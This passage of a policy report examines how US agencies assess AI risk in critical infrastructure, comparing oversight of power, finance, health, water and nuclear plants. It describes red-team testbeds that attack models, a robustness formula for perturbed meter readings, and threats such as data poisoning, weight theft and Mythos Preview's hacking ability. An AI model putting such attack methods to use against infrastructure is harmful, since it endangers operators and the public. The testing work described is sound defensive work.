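The dosing failure is five times as important as the emails when both likelihood and harm are counted. It would do 250 times as much harm, but the emails are 50 times as likely to cause trouble. Ranking by likelihood alone would put the emails first, and ranking by harm alone would overstate the importance of the dosing failure.

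The same figures help the company choose remedies. If it spent $150,000 a year on a filter that stopped every fraudulent email, it would save less than it spent. If it instead spent the money on a backup sensor that halved the chance of a dosing failure, it would save $250,000 a year on average. This is why GAO saw the missing estimates as one cause of the failure to match remedies to risks.

CISA officials pointed out that there was little historical data on AI failures in infrastructure. Without records of a failure, nobody can calculate its precise probability, but a rough estimate is often enough to rank risks. The dosing failure remains the bigger risk as long as its yearly chance is above 0.2%, or once in 500 years, so an expert estimate of between 0.5% and 5% would be enough to rank it higher.

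If the expert's range were 0.05% to 5%, the company would know which figure to investigate before spending money. Ranking by average loss also has limits, because an agency responsible for public health may reasonably care more about one poisoning than about many small thefts that cost the same in total. The agency would still need both figures to make that choice openly.

### What became of the yearly assessments

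CISA improved its template in August 2024 after two workshops with the agencies. The new version had agencies match remedies to particular uses of AI and express some risks as percentages or rankings, but it still did not fully cover likelihood. GAO's one recommendation was that DHS quickly fill the remaining gaps and share the result with every sector agency. DHS agreed and promised new guidance by March 31, 2025.

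The second round of assessments was due at the end of January 2025, and DHS had said in December 2024 that its August template would help agencies finish on time. Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, which ended the yearly requirement. It is not publicly clear how many agencies had finished by then or whether any submitted their assessments afterwards.

As of February 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation as open, and DHS had moved its estimated completion date to March 31, 2027, two years later than promised and more than three years after the first assessments. DHS attributed the delay to the pause on the 2024 infrastructure memorandum.

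The explanation is only partly convincing. GAO wanted DHS to add a few missing steps to a template, and NIST has had a general guide to those steps since 2012. DHS could have added them without settling how much responsibility the states should have. But a better template achieves little if no one has to fill it in, and DHS may not want to issue one that a new policy would soon replace.

Agencies can still assess AI under their general duty in the statute, and some do so in their own sectors. But they no longer have a common deadline or a known requirement to cover AI in all sixteen sectors. CISA therefore has no regular set of comparable reports it can use to find risks that several sectors share.

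The U.S. Code requires GAO to report to Congress every four years on how well the sector agencies carry out their responsibilities, and the next report is due by January 1, 2027. The requirement covers all of the agencies' work, so GAO could examine their work on AI but does not have to.

### Guidance for operators

Operators have received more guidance than the sector agencies have. DHS issued safety and security guidelines in April 2024, based partly on CISA's analysis of the first assessments. The guidelines describe precautions the agencies had reported, such as checking the data and the model, having people monitor automated processes, and writing rules for staff on using AI.

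In November 2024, DHS added a framework that divides responsibility among cloud companies, AI developers and infrastructure operators. Government Technology reported that DHS wrote it with an advisory board on AI safety and security. Without such a division, each party can assume that another has done the checking. For example, a hospital may assume that the developer tested a model for medical use when the developer tested it only for general use. But the framework is voluntary, and CISA officials told GAO that it covered the impact of a failure but not its likelihood.

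The most specific guidance concerns operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. In December 2025, CISA, the NSA's AI Security Center, the FBI and several foreign cybersecurity agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Its four principles are that operators should understand AI's particular risks, decide whether they have a good reason to use it in a control system, set up rules and tests for it, and build in human oversight and safe ways for it to fail.

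The second principle is perhaps the most valuable, because a simpler program that engineers can fully check may work just as well. The document also warns against letting language models make safety decisions in these systems. This is sensible advice, because the models can give different answers to the same question. It also addresses design failures, which warnings about hackers tend to leave out.

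NIST has also been working on a profile that applies its AI Risk Management Framework to critical infrastructure, so that operators do not have to adapt the general version themselves. In December 2025 it announced $20 million for two AI centres with the non-profit MITRE, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyber threats. Both centres are separate from CAISI.

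All of this helps an operator manage its own AI tools, but it doesn't show the government how many operators use a particular tool or what would happen if that tool failed everywhere at once. Small operators may also need someone to explain how the advice applies to their equipment, and CISA has traditionally done this as part of its job.

### CISA's staff

*Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reported in August that nearly 1,000 CISA employees, almost a third of the workforce, had been dismissed or had resigned since Trump took office. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Homeland Security, and several other Democratic representatives asked GAO to examine the effects. They noted in their letter that little was known about how the agency had replaced the lost knowledge.

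CISA has begun to rebuild its staff. Nick Andersen, the acting director, said early in 2026 that he planned to hire about 300 people, and by September the agency was preparing to hire roughly 250, according to Geller. That would replace about a quarter of those who left. New employees would need time to get to know the operators, who may have dealt with the same CISA adviser for years.

In October, CISA published a strategy that included a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reported on November 19 that CISA had also reduced its help to infrastructure operators. Trump's nominee for CISA director, Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir,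 was due to appear before a Senate committee that day.

The losses affect both of CISA's roles in evaluating AI. CISA has to assess the eight sectors for which DHS alone is responsible, and it also writes the template for the other agencies and combines their results. A department such as Energy can continue with its own sector if CISA falls behind, but no other agency has the job of comparing the sectors.

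### Should AI be a sector of its own?

In August 2026, the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that the president create a seventeenth critical infrastructure sector for AI developers and their data centres. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) defines the sector as organisations, facilities and technologies whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy and run AI systems. The sector would include models, data centres, specialised chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers, but not a bank or utility that merely uses AI.

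ARI applies four tests that CISA proposed for new sectors in 2021:

- The sector's members provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
- A disruption would do severe damage to security, the economy, or public health or safety.
- Existing rules and institutions do not manage the sector's risks adequately.
- The sector would benefit from the coordination that comes with the designation.

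The third test is the hardest to pass, and earlier candidates failed partly because of it. Officials said they had left out space because it was already part of many other sectors, and the bioeconomy because its risks were not distinctive enough. ARI argues that AI is different because no agency has authority that matches the scale of its risks, and because some of those risks are unusual, such as the theft of model weights or the poisoning of training data. It also argues that one compromised model could affect many industries, since a few companies make the models that everyone else builds on.

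ARI is right that the concentration is unusual, but the comparison with space could count against its proposal. Officials rejected a space sector because so many other sectors used space systems, and ARI argues that AI is spreading through all of them. The best reply is that ARI's proposed sector covers AI's producers, not its users. This keeps the sector to a manageable size, but it also means that its agency would not evaluate the utility's load-balancing tool or the hospital's diagnostic software, which would stay with the Energy Department and HHS.

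A new sector would therefore help most with attacks on AI companies and least with failures in how operators use AI. It might also help with risks that AI infrastructure and other sectors pose to each other. ARI describes how large data centres cluster in a few regions and could all disconnect from the grid at once during a disturbance. The sudden drop in demand could destabilise the regional power supply, which could interrupt the AI services that other industries rely on. Assessing this risk properly requires knowledge of both data centres and the grid.

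#### What the designation would bring

Designation gives companies access to free federal services, including help after an attack and current threat intelligence. Large AI companies can pay for most security services themselves, so they would probably benefit most from the intelligence. They can already get some of it, because Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national security lets agencies share intelligence with AI companies that want to cooperate.

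ARI also proposes requiring AI companies to report serious cyber incidents under the 2022 statute for critical infrastructure. This would be the most significant change, since it would make voluntary reporting mandatory. Its value depends on the rules CISA has been writing, which were due in October 2025 and were still unfinished nearly a year later. The other proposals include industry-wide security standards, intelligence reports on threats to the industry, and an audit of data centres by a CISA task force.

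American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a narrower seventeenth sector, made up only of AI data centres. The think tank would put CISA in charge and give it more money and staff. This sector would be easier to define because officials can count buildings, but it would leave out much of what worries ARI. For example, a thief could bribe an employee to copy a model's weights without going near a data centre.

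#### Objections from former officials

Two former officials told CyberScoop they expected the government to eventually protect AI companies as critical infrastructure, but doubted that a new sector would be easy to create or would work well.

Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary at DHS, predicted a fight over which agency would lead. Every department would have to agree, and he recalled similar difficulties over space. Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the ARI report with Terrence Kelly, prefers CISA because it already manages eight sectors and deals with problems that cross industries. But the Commerce Department and the Treasury have had more influence on AI policy under Trump, and neither would probably give that up willingly.

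Hayden also noted that frontier models could come under an existing sector, such as information technology. He said ANCHOR-CI lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. That would be much quicker than a presidential memorandum, especially while the current one is under review.

Bob Kolasky, who used to run the CISA centre that wrote the three risk categories, said the existing sectors are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning", so telling AI companies to work like them would not settle much. He also stressed that each sector would still have to understand its own dependence on AI.

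His objection is the strongest because the 2024 audit supports it. Sixteen sectors already had agencies, a legal duty to assess risk and a presidential deadline, yet none produced a complete assessment. A seventeenth sector would probably have had the same gaps, since it would have used the same template. CISA has since lost a third of its staff, and adding a sector without new funding would take people away from the other eight.

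As a middle course, DHS could treat AI developers and their data centres as a subsector of information technology and assess them separately. There is a precedent in election infrastructure, a subsector that had its own AI assessment in 2024. This would not bring the status or all the powers that ARI wants, but it would make one agency responsible for examining the industry's risks as a whole and avoid most of the argument over who should lead.

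## How does evaluation differ between power, finance, health and other sectors?

Evaluation differs mainly in who can compel an operator to act, and when. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical AI products before a company may sell them. Large electric utilities and banks can usually install an AI tool without federal approval, but auditors or examiners may inspect it later. Small water systems mostly receive advice. Power and finance differ more in testing. The Energy Department has built laboratory facilities for testing AI used in the power sector, while the Treasury has mainly written guidance and brought banks, regulators and technology firms together.

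### Electric power

The Energy Department assesses AI risks in the power sector, mainly through its Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER). CESER can test tools and give advice, but utilities don't have to follow that advice. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes the binding standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them.

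#### The 2024 assessment

CESER published an initial assessment of AI in energy infrastructure in 2024. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Outlines 10 Categories of AI Applications for Critical Energy Infrastructure* lists the ten groups of uses the assessment covered, including forecasting, predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and detecting intruders. Active control, in which software operates equipment itself, is probably the most sensitive. An engineer can review a maintenance forecast before acting on it, but a program that controls equipment could open the wrong circuit breaker and cause damage before anyone can intervene.

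CESER sorted the risks into four categories, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DOE rolls out initial assessment report on AI benefits and risks*. Three of them (accidental failures, attacks on AI and attacks using AI) match the categories that CISA gave all the sector agencies. The fourth, which CESER added, is tampering in the supply chain, for example when a vendor builds its product with a free software library that contains malicious code. A separate category makes sense because a utility's own defences do little against a tool that arrives already compromised, so the utility needs to know what the vendor put into it.

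The assessment was probably more useful for finding risks than for ranking them, since GAO found that none of the sector assessments from January 2024 fully evaluated the level of risk. The Energy Department's Idaho National Laboratory later examined consequences. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) covered both high-voltage transmission and the local distribution lines that federal standards leave out.

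#### Testing AI for the grid

In April 2026, CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed, where utilities, vendors and researchers can upload a model and attack it in several ways (U.S. Department of Energy, *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed*, 2026). The results indicate how likely the model is to behave unsafely or reveal private data, and how it performs after a failure or break-in. Users can also compare models to see which is most robust and by how much.

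A program that forecasts electricity demand shows how such a test can work. An attacker might alter the meter readings so slightly that nobody notices. If x is the true set of readings, f(x) is the forecast and δ is a change no larger than some limit ε, a tester can search for

worst shift = max |f(x + δ) − f(x)|, where |δ| ≤ ε

This is a standard way to measure robustness in AI research, and a smaller shift means that the model is harder to mislead.

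The danger to a utility depends on its spare generation as well as the model's score. Suppose a utility expects demand of 10,000 megawatts and keeps 600 megawatts of spare generation ready. If an attacker can lower the model's forecast by 4%, the utility comes up 400 megawatts short, which its reserve covers. If the attacker can lower the forecast by 8%, the shortfall is 800 megawatts and some customers may lose power. A utility with 1,000 megawatts in reserve could cope with either shortfall. The laboratory can measure how far an attacker can shift the forecast, but only the utility knows its reserves on a given day.

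In July, CESER and Livermore extended the work to language models and AI agents with Stormbreaker. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes it as a "dynamic testbed" for power systems and operational technology. Agents need a different test because each action changes the situation they face next. For example, an agent that opens a valve will get a new pressure reading and may respond badly to it, which a fixed list of questions would not reveal.

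Both testbeds improve on the 2024 assessment, which offered little more than categories. But utilities use them voluntarily, and the department announced Mjölnir without publishing results for any specific model. Vendors have no obvious reason to tell their customers about poor results.

The Department of Energy also promotes the AI it tests. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the department's Genesis Mission funds AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Officials told Federal News Network that AI was helping them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another (*Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations*, 2026). CESER is developing a tool with Sandia National Laboratories to help utilities detect cyber threats and locate their source, according to the department's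 *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026).

CESER runs both its testing and its security tools under one programme, AI-FORTS. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* lists three aims for the programme: to defend energy systems against attackers who use AI, to use AI for defence, and to protect the AI itself. Combining the work helps because engineers who build such tools know where they tend to fail. It would still be sensible for a different laboratory to test each tool before utilities rely on it.

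#### Mandatory standards

In 2005, Congress gave FERC authority over grid reliability through section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which makes NERC's standards mandatory once FERC approves them. NERC can then enforce the standards under FERC's supervision, or FERC can enforce them itself, with fines that may exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) cybersecurity standards require utilities to control access, block malicious software, prepare for incidents and manage risks from suppliers, but do not prescribe a particular technology. They therefore apply to any AI tool that can reach protected equipment, even though NERC wrote them with older software in mind.

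Because of this flexibility, NERC does not have to rewrite its standards for every new product, but utilities must work out what the standards mean for AI. T&D World's *7 AI Threats Utilities and Co-ops Are Not Ready For* says that a standard for less critical facilities does not explain how its duties apply to model files or training data. A utility that checks new control software might download a free AI model without realising that the model needs the same checks. FERC (2026) approved stronger protections for the less critical facilities in March, though these cover cybersecurity in general.

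The standards' coverage also depends on geography and voltage. FERC's *2025 Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) notes that Section 215 excludes facilities used in local distribution. If a utility uses AI to reroute power between neighbourhoods after a storm, its state regulator usually oversees that use, and state regulators vary in how much they know about AI.

NERC has also studied AI without making rules about it. The American Public Power Association describes a NERC white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, where such tools are attractive because the grid is growing more complex. Utilities can get warnings from NERC's Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which keeps watch around the clock. Ball (2025) told a House committee that utilities share information with the centre voluntarily, and that NERC keeps the centre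 separate from its enforcement staff to maintain trust.

#### AI in the 2026 audits

FERC's auditors found AI tools inside networks that the CIP standards protect. FERC's examples were everyday products such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. FERC released its staff's lessons from the year's audits on October 13, 2026. *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities on the standards, reports that the audited companies generally controlled these tools but managed the tools' access in different ways.

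The relevant standard requires a utility to approve access to sensitive systems and information, and to withdraw that access when someone no longer needs it. An AI assistant complicates this because an engineer with permission to read a substation's network plans might ask the assistant to summarise them, and the assistant might send a copy to its vendor's computers. If the assistant has its own account, it may also be able to open files that the engineer can't.

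The audits covered several companies, too few to show how common AI is across the grid. They are still unusually good evidence because auditors saw the tools in working networks instead of relying on a survey. FERC did not create a new standard in response.

Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* warns that a vendor can replace the model behind an approved product, or add a feature, without the utility requesting anything. The utility's approval assumes that the tool will stay much the same until the next review, and the change may not affect any of the settings that the standards require the utility to track. Ampyx recommends reopening the approval when a tool gains new permissions, connects to new data, changes its model, or no longer needs a person to approve its actions.

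Ampyx sells this kind of advice, but the problem is real. However, a full review of every new model version could mean starting again every few weeks. A utility could instead repeat a short set of tests for each version and save the full review for changes in what the tool can do.

The auditors also found two cases in which a parent company or contractor controlled generators for several operators from one place. Each operator had rated its own systems as low impact, although together they belonged in the medium category. The standards are stricter for control centres whose equipment matters more to the grid, and a centre that runs generators enters the medium category at 1,500 megawatts in one interconnected grid. Five operators with 400 megawatts each would be below that limit separately, but a single centre controlling all of them would have 2,000 megawatts. AI did not cause this gap,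 but an AI vendor that manages many small plants could also gain control of a large total that the separate ratings don't show.

### Finance

The Treasury assesses AI risks in finance, but only bank supervisors can order a bank to fix an AI tool. The main ones are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Their examiners work with the largest banks throughout the year, so they can ask about a new AI tool long before a periodic audit would cover it.

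#### How supervisors examine a bank's AI

Banks were testing the statistical models they use to set interest rates, detect fraud and estimate losses before chatbots became a concern. A faulty model can cost a bank billions. Guidance that supervisors first issued in 2011 established the practice of having people who did not build a model check it. These reviewers assess whether the design makes sense, compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it once it is in use.

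These checks suit a model that estimates how many borrowers will default, because the bank eventually learns how many did. They are harder to apply to a language model that drafts replies to customers, because there may be no single correct reply and the bank usually can't see the vendor's training data. The bank can still test the language model on examples of its own, limit what the model may do and have employees review risky cases.

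Bank supervisors have two other advantages over regulators in many sectors. They can examine many of the technology companies that serve banks, and since 2022 banks have had to report serious computer incidents to them within 36 hours of determining that the incidents are serious. But Congress let the credit union regulator's power to examine outside technology companies lapse at the end of 2001. A credit union may therefore use the same AI vendor as a bank even though its own regulator has no power to examine that vendor.

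#### The Treasury's reports and the industry councils

Executive Order 14110 required the Treasury to report on AI and cybersecurity in finance, which it did in March 2024 after 42 interviews with financial and technology companies. The report described a growing gap between large banks, which can build their own AI systems, and small ones, which lack the data and staff to do so. It found a similar gap in fraud prevention because small banks, unlike large ones, have too few fraud records to train their own models. In December 2024, the Treasury published a broader report on the uses and risks of AI in finance.

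Interviews are a good way to find problems that banks already know about. They are less likely to reveal that a tool fails under attack, since a bank that hasn't tested for this can't report it.

The Treasury then worked with a council of federal and state financial regulators and with the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, which represents the industry, to turn the findings into practical guidance. According to the Treasury, the two councils formed an Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group of senior executives and officials to address gaps in how the sector uses AI. The Miami Herald's *Treasury warns of AI cybersecurity threat to your bank account* (2026) reports that the Treasury announced the end of that initiative on February 18, 2026.

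One result was a version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for financial companies. It contains 230 control objectives, fewer of which apply to a company that has barely begun to use AI than to one that relies on it. It is much more specific than the general framework and gives banks and examiners a common vocabulary. It is voluntary, but a bank may struggle to explain to an examiner why it ignored guidance that its own regulators helped write.

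#### The response to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, less than two months after the initiative ended. Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of the largest banks to discuss the model's hacking ability. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said Anthropic had agreed to delay a public release while officials studied the risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*. Canadian banks met their central bank the same week, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting.

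On April 27 the Treasury held a wider discussion of cybersecurity and risk management with participants that included banks, insurers, asset managers, technology firms and regulators (U.S. Treasury, *AI Innovation Series*, 2026). The department warned the public about the threat on May 3, and S&P Global reported the following week that regulators were talking to bank executives to assess what Mythos could do.

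The speed owed much to existing relationships. Bessent and Powell could reach the leaders of most of the American banking system with a few invitations, while the water sector has tens of thousands of separate systems. But these conversations could only share what someone had already learned. A bank without access to Mythos could describe its defences but could not show how well they would hold up against the model.

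Access soon became the main complaint. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quotes Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, as saying banks "of all sizes" were concerned about access. She also said regulators were refining their approach to cybersecurity. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter to Bessent on June 3 that cited a prediction that other developers would have similar models within 18 months.

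Giving every small bank its own copy might not help much, because a small bank usually buys its main software from an outside company and may have no right to inspect the code, let alone repair it. One supplier with early access could fix a flaw for hundreds of banks. The government's flaw clearinghouse could also help by warning suppliers before it warns their customers.

#### Gaps in financial oversight

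The Energy Department has testbeds, but the Treasury has no publicly known equivalent where a small bank could compare two AI products before buying one. Large banks can do their own testing, so this gap mainly hurts small banks, which the Treasury's 2024 report described as having fallen behind.

Examiners may know a great deal about how AI performs in banks, but federal rules keep their findings about individual banks confidential. This confidentiality makes sense because news of a serious weakness could frighten depositors or attract thieves. FERC faces a similar problem and publishes lessons from its non-public audits without naming the companies. Bank supervisors could do the same for AI, which would let small banks learn from mistakes that examiners had seen elsewhere.

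Supervisors who examine banks one at a time can also miss that the banks depend on the same model. Fifty banks may each have a backup for the same payment-screening model, but the backup supplier may not have the capacity to serve them all at once. The Treasury and the regulators' council could look for such problems if the supervisors shared their data.

### Health care

Health care has the strongest check before use, but only for products that legally count as medical devices. For example, a company normally needs the FDA's permission to sell a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans.

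For a product of moderate risk, a company can often show the FDA that it is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale, while a riskier or unfamiliar product needs more evidence of its own. The FDA mostly reviews the company's tests instead of running the model itself. It has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, and its public list of them gives hospitals more information than utilities have when buying control software.

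The FDA also has a way to handle changing models, the problem Ampyx raised for the power grid. Since late 2022 the law has let a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes along with the product. For example, the maker of the stroke program might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as its accuracy on a fixed set of scans stayed above an agreed level. The maker could then retrain it without returning to the FDA each time, but would need a new review to have the program look for tumours as well.

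Makers of devices that can connect to the internet must also tell the FDA how they will fix security flaws and provide a list of the software components they used. This partly addresses the supply-chain risk that CESER identified for energy.

Much of the AI that hospitals use is outside the FDA's review. In 2016 Congress excluded administrative software and some software that advises doctors from the definition of a medical device. A tool that schedules surgery or handles insurance claims can still do serious harm if it fails. In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments. The attack exposed data on about 190 million people and left many clinics unable to collect payment. It did not depend on a medical device or, as far as is known, on AI, but an AI tool that processed the same payments would also be outside the FDA's review.

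### Water

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has weaker powers over the computers that control water treatment than over the contents of drinking water. A 2018 law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to their automated systems. Each water system then certifies to the EPA that it has done the assessment but does not submit it. Most of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems are too small to be covered.

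The EPA has struggled to enforce even this light duty. In May 2024 it announced that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic parts of the law. Some had not changed default passwords. For these systems, fixing such problems is more urgent than working out how to test AI, although AI models that are better at hacking would make the problems more dangerous.

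In March 2023, the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two industry groups sued, arguing in part that the agency had exceeded its authority. A court put the policy on hold, and the EPA withdrew it in October. Since then the agency has relied mostly on training, free assessments and advice.

The water sector contrasts most sharply with health care. The maker of AI software that detects strokes must get FDA authorization before selling it, but a company can sell an AI system that controls chlorine pumps without seeking EPA approval. The EPA could act if the water became unsafe, but people might already have drunk it by then.

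WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing organisation, warned members about Mythos nine days after Anthropic announced it. *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the model as changing the speed and scale of existing threats rather than introducing a new kind of attack. It warns that attackers may now need only hours to exploit a newly discovered flaw. This describes the danger fairly, but a utility whose only computer specialist visits once a month would find it hard to act on. The sector's largest gap is in testing, because nothing comparable to Mjölnir is publicly known for AI that runs water treatment.

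### Nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial reactors and can order them to shut down. Under a 2009 rule, each plant must protect the digital systems needed for safety, security and emergency response, following a plan the commission has approved.

A nuclear plant can adopt some new software without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval. Its engineers first assess how the change would affect safety. The plant generally needs approval if the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident, or make a new type of accident possible. Under that test, a plant can easily justify an AI tool that searches technical documents, such as the one at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, but would find it very difficult to justify an AI system that controlled reactor cooling.

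Part of the difficulty is proving that a system almost never fails. Suppose a plant had to show, with 95% confidence, that an AI controller fails less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If the controller passes every one of n independent tests, the number required is roughly

n ≈ 3 / p = 3 / 0.0001 = 30,000

where p is the highest acceptable chance of failure. The tests would have to resemble real emergencies, and nuclear plants fortunately have few of those to learn from. Engineers could use simulations, but then they would have to show that the simulations were realistic. If the vendor updated the model, much of this evidence might no longer apply.

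The commission's 2023 AI strategy classifies uses of AI by how much the machine decides, from systems that inform a human operator to systems that run without one. This is a sensible starting point because it directs the most scrutiny to the systems that people can least easily override. The commission had little experience approving highly autonomous AI when it wrote the strategy. In May 2025, President Trump ordered it to revise its regulations within 18 months, which could change how it reviews such systems.

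### The same AI agent at two utilities

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that watches sensors, schedules repairs and switches equipment on and off. The model runs on the company's own computers. A large electric utility uses the agent to manage transformers and circuit breakers in its high-voltage substations, while a town of 2,500 people uses it to manage the pumps and chlorine dosing in its water system.

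The electric utility must work out how important the affected systems are to the grid and apply the matching CIP standards. It must also control the agent's access and consider the risk from the agent's supplier. NERC's auditors can check its compliance, and FERC can join them or start its own audit. The utility may also ask to test the agent in the Energy Department's facilities, but it doesn't have to. If it uses the agent only on local distribution lines, most of the federal oversight doesn't apply and the state regulator takes over.

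The town is too small to be covered by the 2018 law, so it has no federal duty to assess the agent's risks. A state inspector will check the water and the treatment plant but may never ask about the software. The EPA and CISA can advise the town if it asks. If the town had 3,400 people, it would have to consider its automated systems every five years, but no federal body would have to approve or test the agent.

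Suppose an update makes the agent worse at recognising a faulty sensor. At the electric utility, the agent keeps a damaged transformer running until the transformer fails. At the water system, it acts on a false low chlorine reading and adds too much chlorine. The electric utility is more likely to catch the problem early because it has engineers on duty and must manage changes to its protected systems, though its tracking may miss an update made entirely on the vendor's side. The town may first learn of the problem when a resident complains about the taste of the water.

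CAISI might have tested the underlying model and found it hard to hijack. That result would help both utilities, but it wouldn't show how the agent handles a broken chlorine sensor. The Energy Department could test for the equivalent problem in a substation, but no federal body has a clear duty to do so for the pump.

The agent could still be a good purchase for the town. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicts that AI will both improve operators' tools for detecting attacks and expose operators to new ones. A round-the-clock monitor may be more useful to a town with one part-time operator than to a utility with a staffed control room. The town could keep most of the benefit and avoid much of the danger by fitting the chlorine pump with a simple mechanical limit that the agent cannot change.

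If the vendor sold the agent to thirty towns of this size, a single bad update could affect 75,000 people, even though each town would be below the federal threshold. FERC's auditors look for this kind of concentration in power generation, but the law on water counts the people served by each system separately, even if many systems share the same software.

### The sectors compared

| Sector | Who assesses AI risk | Who can impose binding rules | Tested or published | Main gaps |
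|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power | Energy Department, through CESER and its laboratories | FERC and NERC for the high-voltage grid; states for local distribution | 2024 risk assessment; Mjölnir and Stormbreaker testbeds; lessons from the 2026 audits | AI-specific standards; consistent oversight of local distribution; control of vendors' updates |
| Finance | Treasury, with the regulators' and industry councils | Bank supervisors; other federal and state regulators for other firms | Two Treasury reports in 2024; a voluntary AI risk framework in 2026 | A shared place to test products; support for small banks; published lessons from examinations |
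| Health care | Department of Health and Human Services; FDA for medical devices | FDA for devices | Public list of authorised AI devices; reviews of manufacturers' evidence | Review of administrative and other AI that is not a medical device |
| Water | EPA, with help from CISA | EPA and states for water quality; limited federal powers over cybersecurity | Guidance and warnings; operators keep their own risk assessments | Testing of AI control systems; any federal assessment duty for the smallest systems |
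| Nuclear power plants | Nuclear Regulatory Commission for plant safety; Homeland Security for the sector | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | AI strategy of 2023; review of changes that could affect safety | An established way to prove that AI is reliable enough for safety systems |

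## What is the public told?

Federal agencies publish detailed evaluations of Chinese AI models and plenty of security advice, but very little about how dangerous current American models are. The rules for reviewing American models before release are secret. The White House finished them in the summer of 2026, and in October it refused to give any part of them to a group that had sued to obtain them.

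### What each agency publishes

| Agency | What anyone can read | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Evaluations of Chinese models; research on testing methods; draft guidance | Nearly all results for American models |
| NSA | Security advisories; guidance written with other agencies | Cyber benchmarks, the threshold for covered frontier models, and any results |
| CISA | Directives to civilian agencies; guidance for operators | Most of the sector assessments that agencies sent to Homeland Security |
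| Treasury | Two reports on AI in finance from 2024; announcements about the Gold Eagle clearinghouse | The early-access framework; any terms for joining the clearinghouse |
| Energy Department | A 2024 assessment of AI in energy; descriptions of its testbeds | Findings from nuclear red-teaming; testbed results for particular models |
| FERC | Lessons from its audits, without company names | The audits themselves |
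| FDA | A list of authorised devices that use AI | Much of the evidence that manufacturers submit |

Agencies publish advice much more readily than test results, because advice is useful only if people read it and a result may embarrass a company or reveal a weakness. A hospital can follow advice without seeing any test results, but it needs the results to choose between two models.

Most of what the public knows about the 17 sector assessments of January 2024 comes from GAO's audit, which found gaps in all of them but did not name the sectors. The Energy Department published an assessment for its own sector that year, so secrecy was avoidable. Operators in other sectors usually can't check whether the responsible agency considered a particular AI tool.

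### CAISSI's published evaluations

The centre has published at least eight evaluations of particular models, most of which appear on NIST's running list of its work. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute* identifies the American models in the first two, which the centre tested jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute.

| Published | Model | Origin | When the centre tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
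| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version (Anthropic); joint with Britain | American | Before release |
| December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI); joint with Britain | American | Before release |
| September 30, 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | Chinese | After release |
| December 12, 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Chinese | After release |
| May 1, 2026 | V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | Chinese | After release |
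| July 17, 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Chinese | After release |
| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI); joint with Britain | Chinese | After launch, before Moonshot published the weights |
| September 17, 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Chinese | After release |

No American model has been the main subject of a published evaluation since 2024, though the centre has kept testing them. By early May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations but published only five reports, covering seven models. Even if NIST counts each model as a separate evaluation, more than 30 were still unpublished. Some may have been brief or repeated tests of one model, so the number is a poor measure of how much important information is missing.

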